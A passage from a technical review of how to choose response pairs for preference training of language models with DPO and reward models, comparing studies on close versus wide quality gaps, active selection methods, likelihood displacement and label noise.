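*Reviving The Classics*, by the three researchers who proposed comparing responses to different prompts, tests the two factors in the formula separately. The researchers generated responses with three language models, used public reward models as annotators, and compared eight ways of choosing pairs. Entropy sampling chose the pairs with predicted win rates closest to 50%. Another method chose the pairs with the widest predicted gaps, and a third used only differences in features. D-optimal selection, which uses both factors, produced the most accurate reward models and the most stable results.

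Every method improved when pairs could combine responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved the most. This would make sense if close pairs from a single prompt are often too similar in content, since responses to different prompts can be equal in quality but have little else in common. The earlier caution about simulated annotators applies here too.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the most direct case for labeling near ties. They aim to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair. If the estimated difference for a pair is 3 ± 2, the winner is already clear and further labels are wasted. If the estimate is 0.2 ± 0.5, the winner is still in doubt even though the uncertainty is smaller. D-optimal designs don't make this distinction because they are based only on the size of the uncertainty. Zhao and Jun instead minimize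 the largest ratio of uncertainty to difference over all pairs, and they report needing fewer labels than existing methods.

Their goal gives near ties a great deal of weight, because it counts a mistake on a gap of 0.1 as heavily as one on a gap of 4. Yet a policy that picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses loses almost nothing. Their criterion also identifies the pairs whose order is still uncertain, but these are not always the best pairs to label, because labels on other pairs with the same features reduce that uncertainty too.

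### A criterion based on the trained policy

Han and colleagues start from the quality of the policy after DPO instead of the accuracy of a reward model. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds are proportional to

trace(I · Σ⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of labels, and the matrix I describes how strongly the policy's output changes with each parameter. Σ is the average, over the chosen pairs, of the squared difference between the two responses' features, which are the gradients of their implicit rewards. A good set of pairs therefore covers the directions in which a parameter error would change the policy most.

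The factor p(1 − p) does not appear in Σ. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, so p(1 − p) cannot fall below some positive number, and that number becomes part of the constant in front of the upper bound. If gaps can be as large as 4, one pair can carry up to 14 times as much information as another, but the constant does not reflect this difference. In the linear case, the constant also grows with the number of independent directions to learn. The bounds support choosing pairs with varied content, but they don't settle whether those pairs should be close in quality.

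The researchers tested the criterion in simulations with known rewards. The ideal design requires the parameters of the best policy, which are unknown in advance, so they used the starting model's parameters instead, with almost no loss in performance. When they drew pairs in proportion to the starting policy's probabilities, as ordinary sampling does, the results were poor and improved little with more labels, because a concentrated policy keeps producing the same few likely responses. In a simulation with 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, their method's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier design method, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, an active-learning method.

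They also trained two language models. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they chose 175 comparisons for labelling, either from 1,000 prompts with two responses each or by picking one pair from the eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both versions gave a better balance between positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model than arbitrary pairs did. With Pythia-2.8B, they selected half or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with the dataset's chosen responses, it preferred the resulting policy's answers more often than those of a policy trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. Neither experiment compared the criterion with a rule based on the quality gap, so they don't directly test the value of near ties.

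### Active selection while the policy is training

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive the same two factors for a reward model of any form. They write that feedback is most informative when responses are of similar quality, and add that the gradients of the two rewards must also differ greatly. Their sampling method has two modes, each used half of the time:

1. The current policy writes both responses in the usual way.
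2. One response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back toward it.

For the second mode, the program multiplies the policy's logits by 1 + β and subtracts β times the reference model's, or multiplies them by 1 − β and adds β times the reference model's. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments, the change is small. If the policy's implicit rewards are roughly right, the first version produces better responses than the second, so PILAF slightly widens the average gap, despite the argument that the responses are similar in quality.

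The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B by iterative DPO, with a reward model supplying the labels.

| Sampling method | Reward | Divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary draws | −10.16 | 35.2 |
| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 |
| One draw from the policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 |

PILAF gave the highest reward and reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating its pairs takes 50% more compute than generating ordinary ones, but labeling them costs no more. According to the theory, the gain comes from a closer match between the DPO gradient and the direction that improves the policy most. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the quality gap.

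In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO and compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active rule. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They used several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The active rule did not consistently win more comparisons, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

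Active selection did help when training was unstable. In the harmlessness experiments, Gemma-2B trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points on standard benchmarks, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its scores hardly changed. Stronger models benefited much less.

These results are sometimes relevant to near ties only as a contrast, because the rule selects pairs with wide margins. At the start of training, every implicit margin is 0, so its selection of pairs is arbitrary. The experiment is good evidence against this rule for small models, but a rule that selected close pairs with different content could perform differently.

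Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, select pairs by how much the policy still has to learn from them. They argue that a pair with a wide score gap is of little use if the policy already prefers the better response. Their measure is the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one, so it is highest where the policy most strongly favors the rejected response. An algorithm groups similar prompts and samples more from groups with high values, which avoids generating responses to every prompt. The method matched the results of training on the full data with about a third of the computation.

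They present the measure as a substitute for the size of the DPO gradient, but the two are only loosely related, because the difference between two log-probabilities does not determine how steeply that difference changes with the parameters. Pairs on which the policy and the label disagree are also more likely to be mislabelled. If 20% of labels are wrong and the policy independently ranks 80% of pairs correctly, half of the pairs on which they disagree are mislabelled. The method is therefore safer with an accurate annotator than with a noisy one.

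Melikidze and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for choosing pairs with wide gaps. They compared their gap-seeking rules with several rules for dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm learns from pairwise contests. One of those rules picks the pair with the most uncertain win probability. It favours close pairs because the same uncertainty in reward makes the win probability most uncertain when the responses are close. Another makes two random guesses at the best response, so it often pairs two good ones. Pairs chosen by the gap-seeking rules produced better reward models and better DPO policies than pairs chosen by either of these two rules.

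### Why the experiments disagree

The pool of candidates is part of the explanation. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models, whose responses differ in content as well as quality, so choosing pairs with wide gaps also tends to produce large differences in features. In the online experiments of Oh and colleagues, all candidates came from one policy. Any two are likely to be fairly similar, so a selection rule has less room to improve on random choice.

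The studies also used different annotators. In the simulations by Han and colleagues and the PILAF experiments, labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs had only the errors that model predicts. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the judge. If its errors are concentrated on close pairs or reflect a preference for a style, wide pairs gain an advantage that the simulations leave out.

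The effect of widening the gap also depends on its starting size. In the earlier example with a spread of 1 and an annotator error of 1, two random responses differ by about 2.0s on average, close to the best gap for learning the scale. Pairing the best of five with the worst raises the average gap to about 4.2s, at which a label carries about 40% less information about scale. With a spread of 0.3, the same selection raises the gap from about 0.6s to 1.3s, and the information per label more than triples. A developer whose policy produces very similar responses can therefore gain from wider gaps even if every assumption behind the case for near ties holds.

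## What training experiments show about small and large gaps

Several teams have tested how useful close pairs are by sorting labelled pairs by margin, training a policy on each group and comparing the policies. The policies trained on pairs with moderate or wide margins usually perform better. But much of this advantage seems to come from the quality of the preferred responses, which tends to be higher when the margin is wide.

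### Training on one band of margins at a time

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback's response pairs into three bands by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each band and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The model trained on the pairs with the largest differences scored best on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on the pairs with the smallest differences scored worst. The sets were the same size, so data volume cannot explain this. When the model was trained on close pairs, the loss also fell more slowly and the implicit margins were smaller, as one would expect if many of the labels were nearly random.

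Close pairs make up much of UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues say about half of its 61,000 pairs differ by less than 1, but in their figures for specific cut-offs, only 31% of pairs fall below 1, with 12% below 0.5 and 50% below 1.5.

In another experiment, ordinary DPO gained little from training on 2,000 pairs with equal ratings, for which the choice of a preferred response was arbitrary. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good responses and to 3.3% with bad ones.

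Results like these are the usual argument for discarding close pairs. Deng and colleagues, in *Less is More*, select pairs with wide margins. SelectiveDPO, also from 2025, drops the pairs with the highest DPO loss on a validation set. When Pang and colleagues tested SelectiveDPO on Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.4%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. The settings may have been wrong for that model, but such a large drop is a reason to be wary of copying a filter from one model to another.

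### Evidence for moderate margins

He et al. found that response pairs with very wide score margins can be worse for training than pairs with narrow ones. An AI judge scored each response in their 17-model pool from 0 to 9. They sorted pairs into three groups of balanced size, with margins of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on each group with DPO.

The moderate group gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.3 points above the narrow group and 5.4 above the wide group. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the moderate group led the narrow group by only 0.2 points but the wide group by 11.8. The ranking was the same when a Qwen model replaced Llama as the judge.

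The mix of models in the pool may explain part of the wide group's poor result. In a pair with a margin of at least 4, the rejected response can score at most 5. Phi-3-mini, by far the weakest model in the pool, probably wrote many of the rejected responses in that group. A policy could fit those labels by learning to avoid patterns typical of Phi-3-mini's responses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also favour pairs from the middle of a range, but they measure each pair by its effect on training. A pair's influence is the dot product of the gradient of the loss on that pair and the gradient of the average loss on a set of validation pairs. An update on a pair with high influence should also reduce the validation loss.

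They trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, split the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third:

- With the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose and the average implicit margin became negative, meaning that the policy tended to favour the rejected responses.
- With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.
- With the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a few pairs gained very large margins while many others lost ground.

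Calculating influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with one billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two faster measures, which took five minutes. One is the policy's implicit margin. The other is the difference between the policy's loss on a pair and the loss of a second model trained on the validation set. They keep pairs in the middle range on both measures. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against each model's own supervised version.

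| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% in the middle range on both measures | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the pairs dropped by the middle-range rule | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The middle-range rule also beat a rule from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* on this benchmark, by 6 points for Llama but by less than half a point for Qwen. Generating new pairs from the supervised model worked better still for Qwen, at 74.1%.

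These results are only indirect evidence about the quality gap, because a low implicit margin does not necessarily mean that the two responses are close in quality. The selected pairs also overlapped less between models from different families than between models from the same family, which supports the researchers' view that a pair can help one model and harm another. If so, no fixed range of margins would suit every model.

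### A sweep from narrow to very wide margins

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) varied the minimum margin in Direct Nash Optimization. The method is in practice a form of iterative DPO, though in theory it looks for a policy whose responses no other policy's would beat more than half of the time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o adds one and then rates them all from 0 to 6. The preferred response in each pair must score at least 5.

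Under the theory, the policy should match a graded preference, but DPO treats each label as certain. This simplification is most accurate when one response is far better than the other, which is a reason to use pairs with wide margins. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent. The untrained model scored 31.7%.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating, preferred and rejected | Win rate |
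|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 and 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 and 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 and 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 and 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 and 0.92 | 38.1% |

The sweep by Tsai and colleagues does not establish a best margin. A margin of 3 gave the highest result, but all five results lie within 2.4 points, and they trained each version only once. The standard error of a single raw win rate is up to 1.9 points.

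Training on 1,815 pairs with very wide margins produced a gain of 6.4 points, while training on 148,764 pairs produced a gain of 4.9, so the wide-margin pairs were far more efficient per label. With 32 pairs per update, one pass through the smaller set takes 57 updates, compared with more than 4,600 for the larger set.

The sweep provides less evidence about close pairs. A minimum margin of 1 still includes all the wide pairs, and judging by the counts, about 60% of that set had a margin of exactly 1. No version used only close pairs, and none omitted the filter. Tsai and colleagues note that the researchers who proposed the method in 2024 compared filtering with training on all pairs and found filtering better.

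### What else changes with the margin

A stricter margin leaves fewer pairs, as the counts above show, so comparing margins often also means comparing dataset sizes. Dataset size may matter little in this method. When Tsai and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt in a separate test, the number of pairs ranged from 6,733 to 68,819, but the win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%.

The quality of the preferred response also tends to rise with the gap. Suppose both responses come from one source with normally distributed quality and mean m. The average of their qualities is independent of the difference, so its expected value is m at any gap. In a pair with gap Δ, the better response has an expected quality of m + Δ/2 and the worse one m − Δ/2. Selecting pairs with a gap of 3 instead of 1 therefore raises the expected quality of the preferred response by 1, and a policy may improve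 simply because it has better examples.

Rating scales add to this effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, a margin of 4 requires a 5 and a 1, but a margin of 1 can come from a 2 and a 1. In the Direct Nash Optimization sweep, preferred responses had to score at least 5, which removed most of this problem. Their average rating varied by only 0.2, which may be why the margin made so little difference there.

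When responses come from a pool of models, changing the minimum margin also changes how many of them each model wrote. GPT-4o wrote about 30% of the preferred responses at minimum margins of 1 and 2, and 35% to 38% at wider ones. Even a small change in the sources can affect results more than the gap does. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), adding 10% on-policy data to a good set of pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%.

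Even if a developer matches datasets on size, sources and preferred responses, they cannot vary the quality gap between responses alone, because a wider gap then requires a worse rejected response.

### The preferred response against the gap

Pan and colleagues came closest to separating these effects. They collected five responses to each prompt and sorted them into quality tiers with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with DPO on pairs from different tiers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

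| Preferred response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Varying the rejected response while always preferring the best one changed the result by less than 3 points, compared with up to 10.7 points from varying the preferred response while always rejecting the worst one. Training on pairs of the two best responses produced a better policy than training on pairs of the second-best and the worst, even though the gap between the two best was much narrower.

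Another test paired the same preferred responses with two sets of rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points of reward raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. With another set of preferred responses, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap almost unchanged helped much more, raising the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% in one comparison and from 21.3% to 28.4% in another.

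On a common scale, raising the reward of both responses by one point increased the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while lowering the reward of the rejected response alone by one point increased it by 0.3 to 0.9. In an ordinary pair from the same source, a one-point wider gap means that the preferred response scores half a point higher and the rejected one half a point lower. If the effects are roughly linear, 85% to 91% of the resulting benefit comes from the improvement in the preferred response.

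Pan and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions P₊ and P₋, that policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · (P₊(y | x) / P₋(y | x))^(1/β)

If the preferred source rarely writes mediocre or terrible responses, replacing mediocre rejected responses with terrible ones hardly changes the ratio for good responses or the probability that the trained policy assigns to them. The policy still needs some contrast between preferred and rejected responses, because the ratio is 1 everywhere when their distributions are identical.

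They also prove that when the rejected responses come from the current policy and β is small, DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In their UltraFeedback experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8%.

He and colleagues found a similar effect when they held the distribution of margins fixed. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher on average than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. When they improved one dataset step by step, restricting it to moderate margins added 0.5 points and requiring higher scores added another 1.4.

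In the delta learning experiment, the benefit of wider gaps levelled off, and improving the preferred responses added little once they were as good as the policy's own. The value of quality therefore depends on the policy's starting level. In Pan and colleagues' controlled test, even the narrowest gap averaged 1.3 points of reward. If the reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the better response would win about 79% of the time at that gap. The test shows that a moderate gap can be enough, but it does not cover datasets full of near ties, where an annotator would often label the worse response as preferred.

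### How a correct label can make a good response less likely

Close pairs can cause problems in training even when their labels are correct. DPO can lower the probability of both responses, including the preferred one, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest. Let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO update moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. For a small step, and leaving out a positive factor common to all three lines,

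change in log π(y⁺) = ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

change in log π(y⁻) = g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

change in the difference = ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²

Displacement then happens in five steps:

1. The two responses use similar words in similar contexts, so their gradients point in similar directions and g⁺ · g⁻ is large.
2. The part of the update that pushes the rejected response down therefore pushes the preferred one down too.
3. If g⁺ · g⁻ is greater than ‖g⁺‖², this downward push is stronger than the upward push, and the preferred response becomes less likely.
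4. The rejected response falls even further, so the implicit margin grows and the loss decreases. Training appears to be working.
5. All probabilities must add up to one, so the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either.

Suppose g⁺ has length 1 and g⁻ has length 1.5.

| Change after one update | Very similar directions (cosine 0.9) | Mostly different directions (cosine 0.2) |
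|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response | −0.35 | +0.70 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −0.90 | −1.95 |
| Difference between them | +0.55 | +2.65 |

Even when similarity is high, a small update can lower the preferred response's probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. This is more common when the rejected response is longer or contains less likely words.

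Suppose two explanations of why leaves turn red are nearly identical, but one adds a sentence saying that frost is the cause, and the annotator correctly rejects that one. Training on this pair may still make the whole shared explanation less likely, because the policy represents it in almost the same way in both responses. A quite different explanation that the annotator never read then becomes more likely.

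A correct label can also overstate a small difference, since a plain label does not record how strong the preference was.

Pang and colleagues suggest displacement as a reason why close pairs train poorly, but their results give this explanation limited support. Displacement depends on how similar the policy's gradients are, whereas they grouped pairs into bands by rating. In UltraFeedback, pairs with close ratings tended to be further apart on a measure of meaning. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that the measure is flawed.

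Methods designed to prevent displacement did not help in these tests either. Ordinary DPO gave Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Three modified losses, including one that adds an imitation term to every pair, gave between 4.3% and 4.6%. Filtering out pairs likely to cause displacement gave 8.1% with 90% of the data kept and 6.2% with half kept. These methods may have needed more tuning, but noisy labels seem at least as likely as displacement to explain the poor results from UltraFeedback's close pairs.

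### Imitating the preferred response in close pairs

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which uses close pairs differently. They sort the pairs from the widest margin to the narrowest and apply DPO until the margin falls below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, they ignore the rejected response and train the policy to imitate the preferred one, as in supervised fine-tuning.

Imitation directly raises the probability of the preferred response, which prevents displacement on those examples. A wrong label also does less harm, because the policy still imitates a good response when annotators pick the slightly worse of two good ones. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

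| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Imitation below a difference of 0.5, DPO on the rest | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Imitation below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Imitation below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Imitation of all preferred responses, no DPO | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Imitation helped only when confined to the closest pairs. At a cut-off of 1, the length-controlled win rate was already lower than with ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's preferred responses are not good enough for large-scale imitation. Pan and colleagues had much more success with imitation, but they used the best of five responses to each prompt.

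To simulate errors in the ratings, Pang and colleagues also swapped two groups, using DPO on the closest tenth of the pairs and imitation on the next tenth. The length-controlled rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, which fits the view that the closest pairs do harm under DPO. The raw rate remained high at 30.3%, similar to SelectiveDPO's. Training on clear pairs first may therefore account for much of the raw gain, with or without imitation.

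Other results are mixed. MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B from 5.1% to 7.7% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 19.5% to 29.5%. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored 16.6% with Llama-3-8B, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. Length probably contributed to MixDPO's wins, although the researchers say that imitation counteracts overly long answers. MixDPO's raw win rate was 22 points above its length-controlled rate, compared with 7 points for DPO.

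The experiment shows that close pairs can contain useful responses. It is weaker evidence that the pairs' labels are useful, because choosing the other response in each pair might have worked almost as well.

### Methods that favour close comparisons

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) use close pairs to teach fine differences in mathematical reasoning. A model solves each of 450 problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. An AI judge scores every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

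Training has two phases, both using DPO. The first uses 3,150 pairs that compare the best strategy's solution with another strategy's, with an average margin of 0.35. The second uses 2,680 pairs of solutions that follow the same strategy, most of them an original and its corrected version. This second phase is meant to teach the model to carry out its chosen strategy well.

Pairs with margins below 0.15 make up only 25% of the data in the second phase, although Mohsin, Umer and Fox write that this phase prioritizes them. Pairs with margins of at least 0.30 make up 45%. The selected pairs had an average margin of 0.24, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for pairs sampled uniformly, so the selection shifted the data towards larger margins.

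Mohsin and colleagues' complete method raised the accuracy of strategy choice from 35–46% to 68–78% across seven models, and improved answers by up to 6.6 points. The strategies, the corrections and the order of training also contributed to these gains. The results are consistent with some close pairs being useful, but the method combines those pairs with a larger number of clear ones.

Experiments on prompt selection give stronger support for fairly close comparisons. He and colleagues collected five scored responses to each prompt and grouped the prompts by how much the scores varied. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less trained the best policies, which led by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard. Very wide score gaps are rare on such prompts. The researchers argue that the policy has to learn subtle differences instead of obvious errors. Low variance may also identify prompts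 that most models in the pool answer well. If so, higher-quality preferred responses would explain part of the gain.

### How reward models respond to flipped labels

Near ties are less of a problem if reward models can be trained well despite many wrong labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by randomly reversing labels in four preference datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are reversed.

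The reported figures suggest a larger loss of accuracy. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. If a reward model was originally right on 70% of pairs, keeping 95% of that accuracy means being right on 66.5%, while keeping 79% means about 55%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

With enough data, a reward model can still learn the right order from labels that include random reversals, because these pull a win rate towards 50% but cannot move it past that point unless they affect more than half of the labels. The reversals do make the model less confident. With 30% of labels reversed, a preference of 90% becomes 66%, and the reward difference that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues observed this effect in the predicted probabilities, which moved towards 50%.

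Accuracy does not reflect the smaller differences in reward, but they matter for policy training because a policy trained on shrunken rewards changes too little. Label noise also did more harm in the iterative DPO test described earlier, where reversing 10% of the labels was enough to turn a gain in the third round into a loss.

Random label reversals are a harsher test than near ties in that they also corrupt obvious comparisons. But they are milder in that they do not favour any kind of response, whereas annotators' mistakes may consistently favour long answers.

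Shen and colleagues also compared random pairs with an equal number of pairs whose responses had a similarity score below 0.8. The dissimilar pairs often improved the smallest reward model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Larger models may detect small differences more easily. But the test measured similarity of meaning, so it does not show how these models handle pairs of nearly equal quality.

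### Results by study

The margins below come from different scales, so a margin of 2 in one study does not equal a margin of 2 in another.

| Study | Margin used | Learner | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, three bands | Difference in UltraFeedback ratings | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Widest band |
| Pang and colleagues, MixDPO | Difference in UltraFeedback ratings | Llama-3-8B, DPO and imitation | DPO at 0.5 or more, imitation below |
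| He and colleagues | Difference in AI judge's scores, 0 to 9 | Tulu 8B, DPO | 2 or 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit margin and loss difference | Llama, Qwen and Pythia models, DPO | Middle range, which varies by model |
| Tsai and colleagues | Minimum difference in GPT-4o's ratings, 0 to 6 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, iterative DPO | 3, but no clear difference from 1 to 5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Difference in reward model's scores | Tulu 8B, DPO | Wider, by 0.8 to 1.4 points with identical preferred responses |
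| Mohsin and colleagues | Difference in AI judge's scores, 0 to 1 | Seven language models, DPO | Not tested separately; mixture of narrow and wide |
| Shen and colleagues | Similarity of meaning | Reward models, 350 million to 7 billion parameters | Dissimilar pairs for the smallest model, little difference for others |
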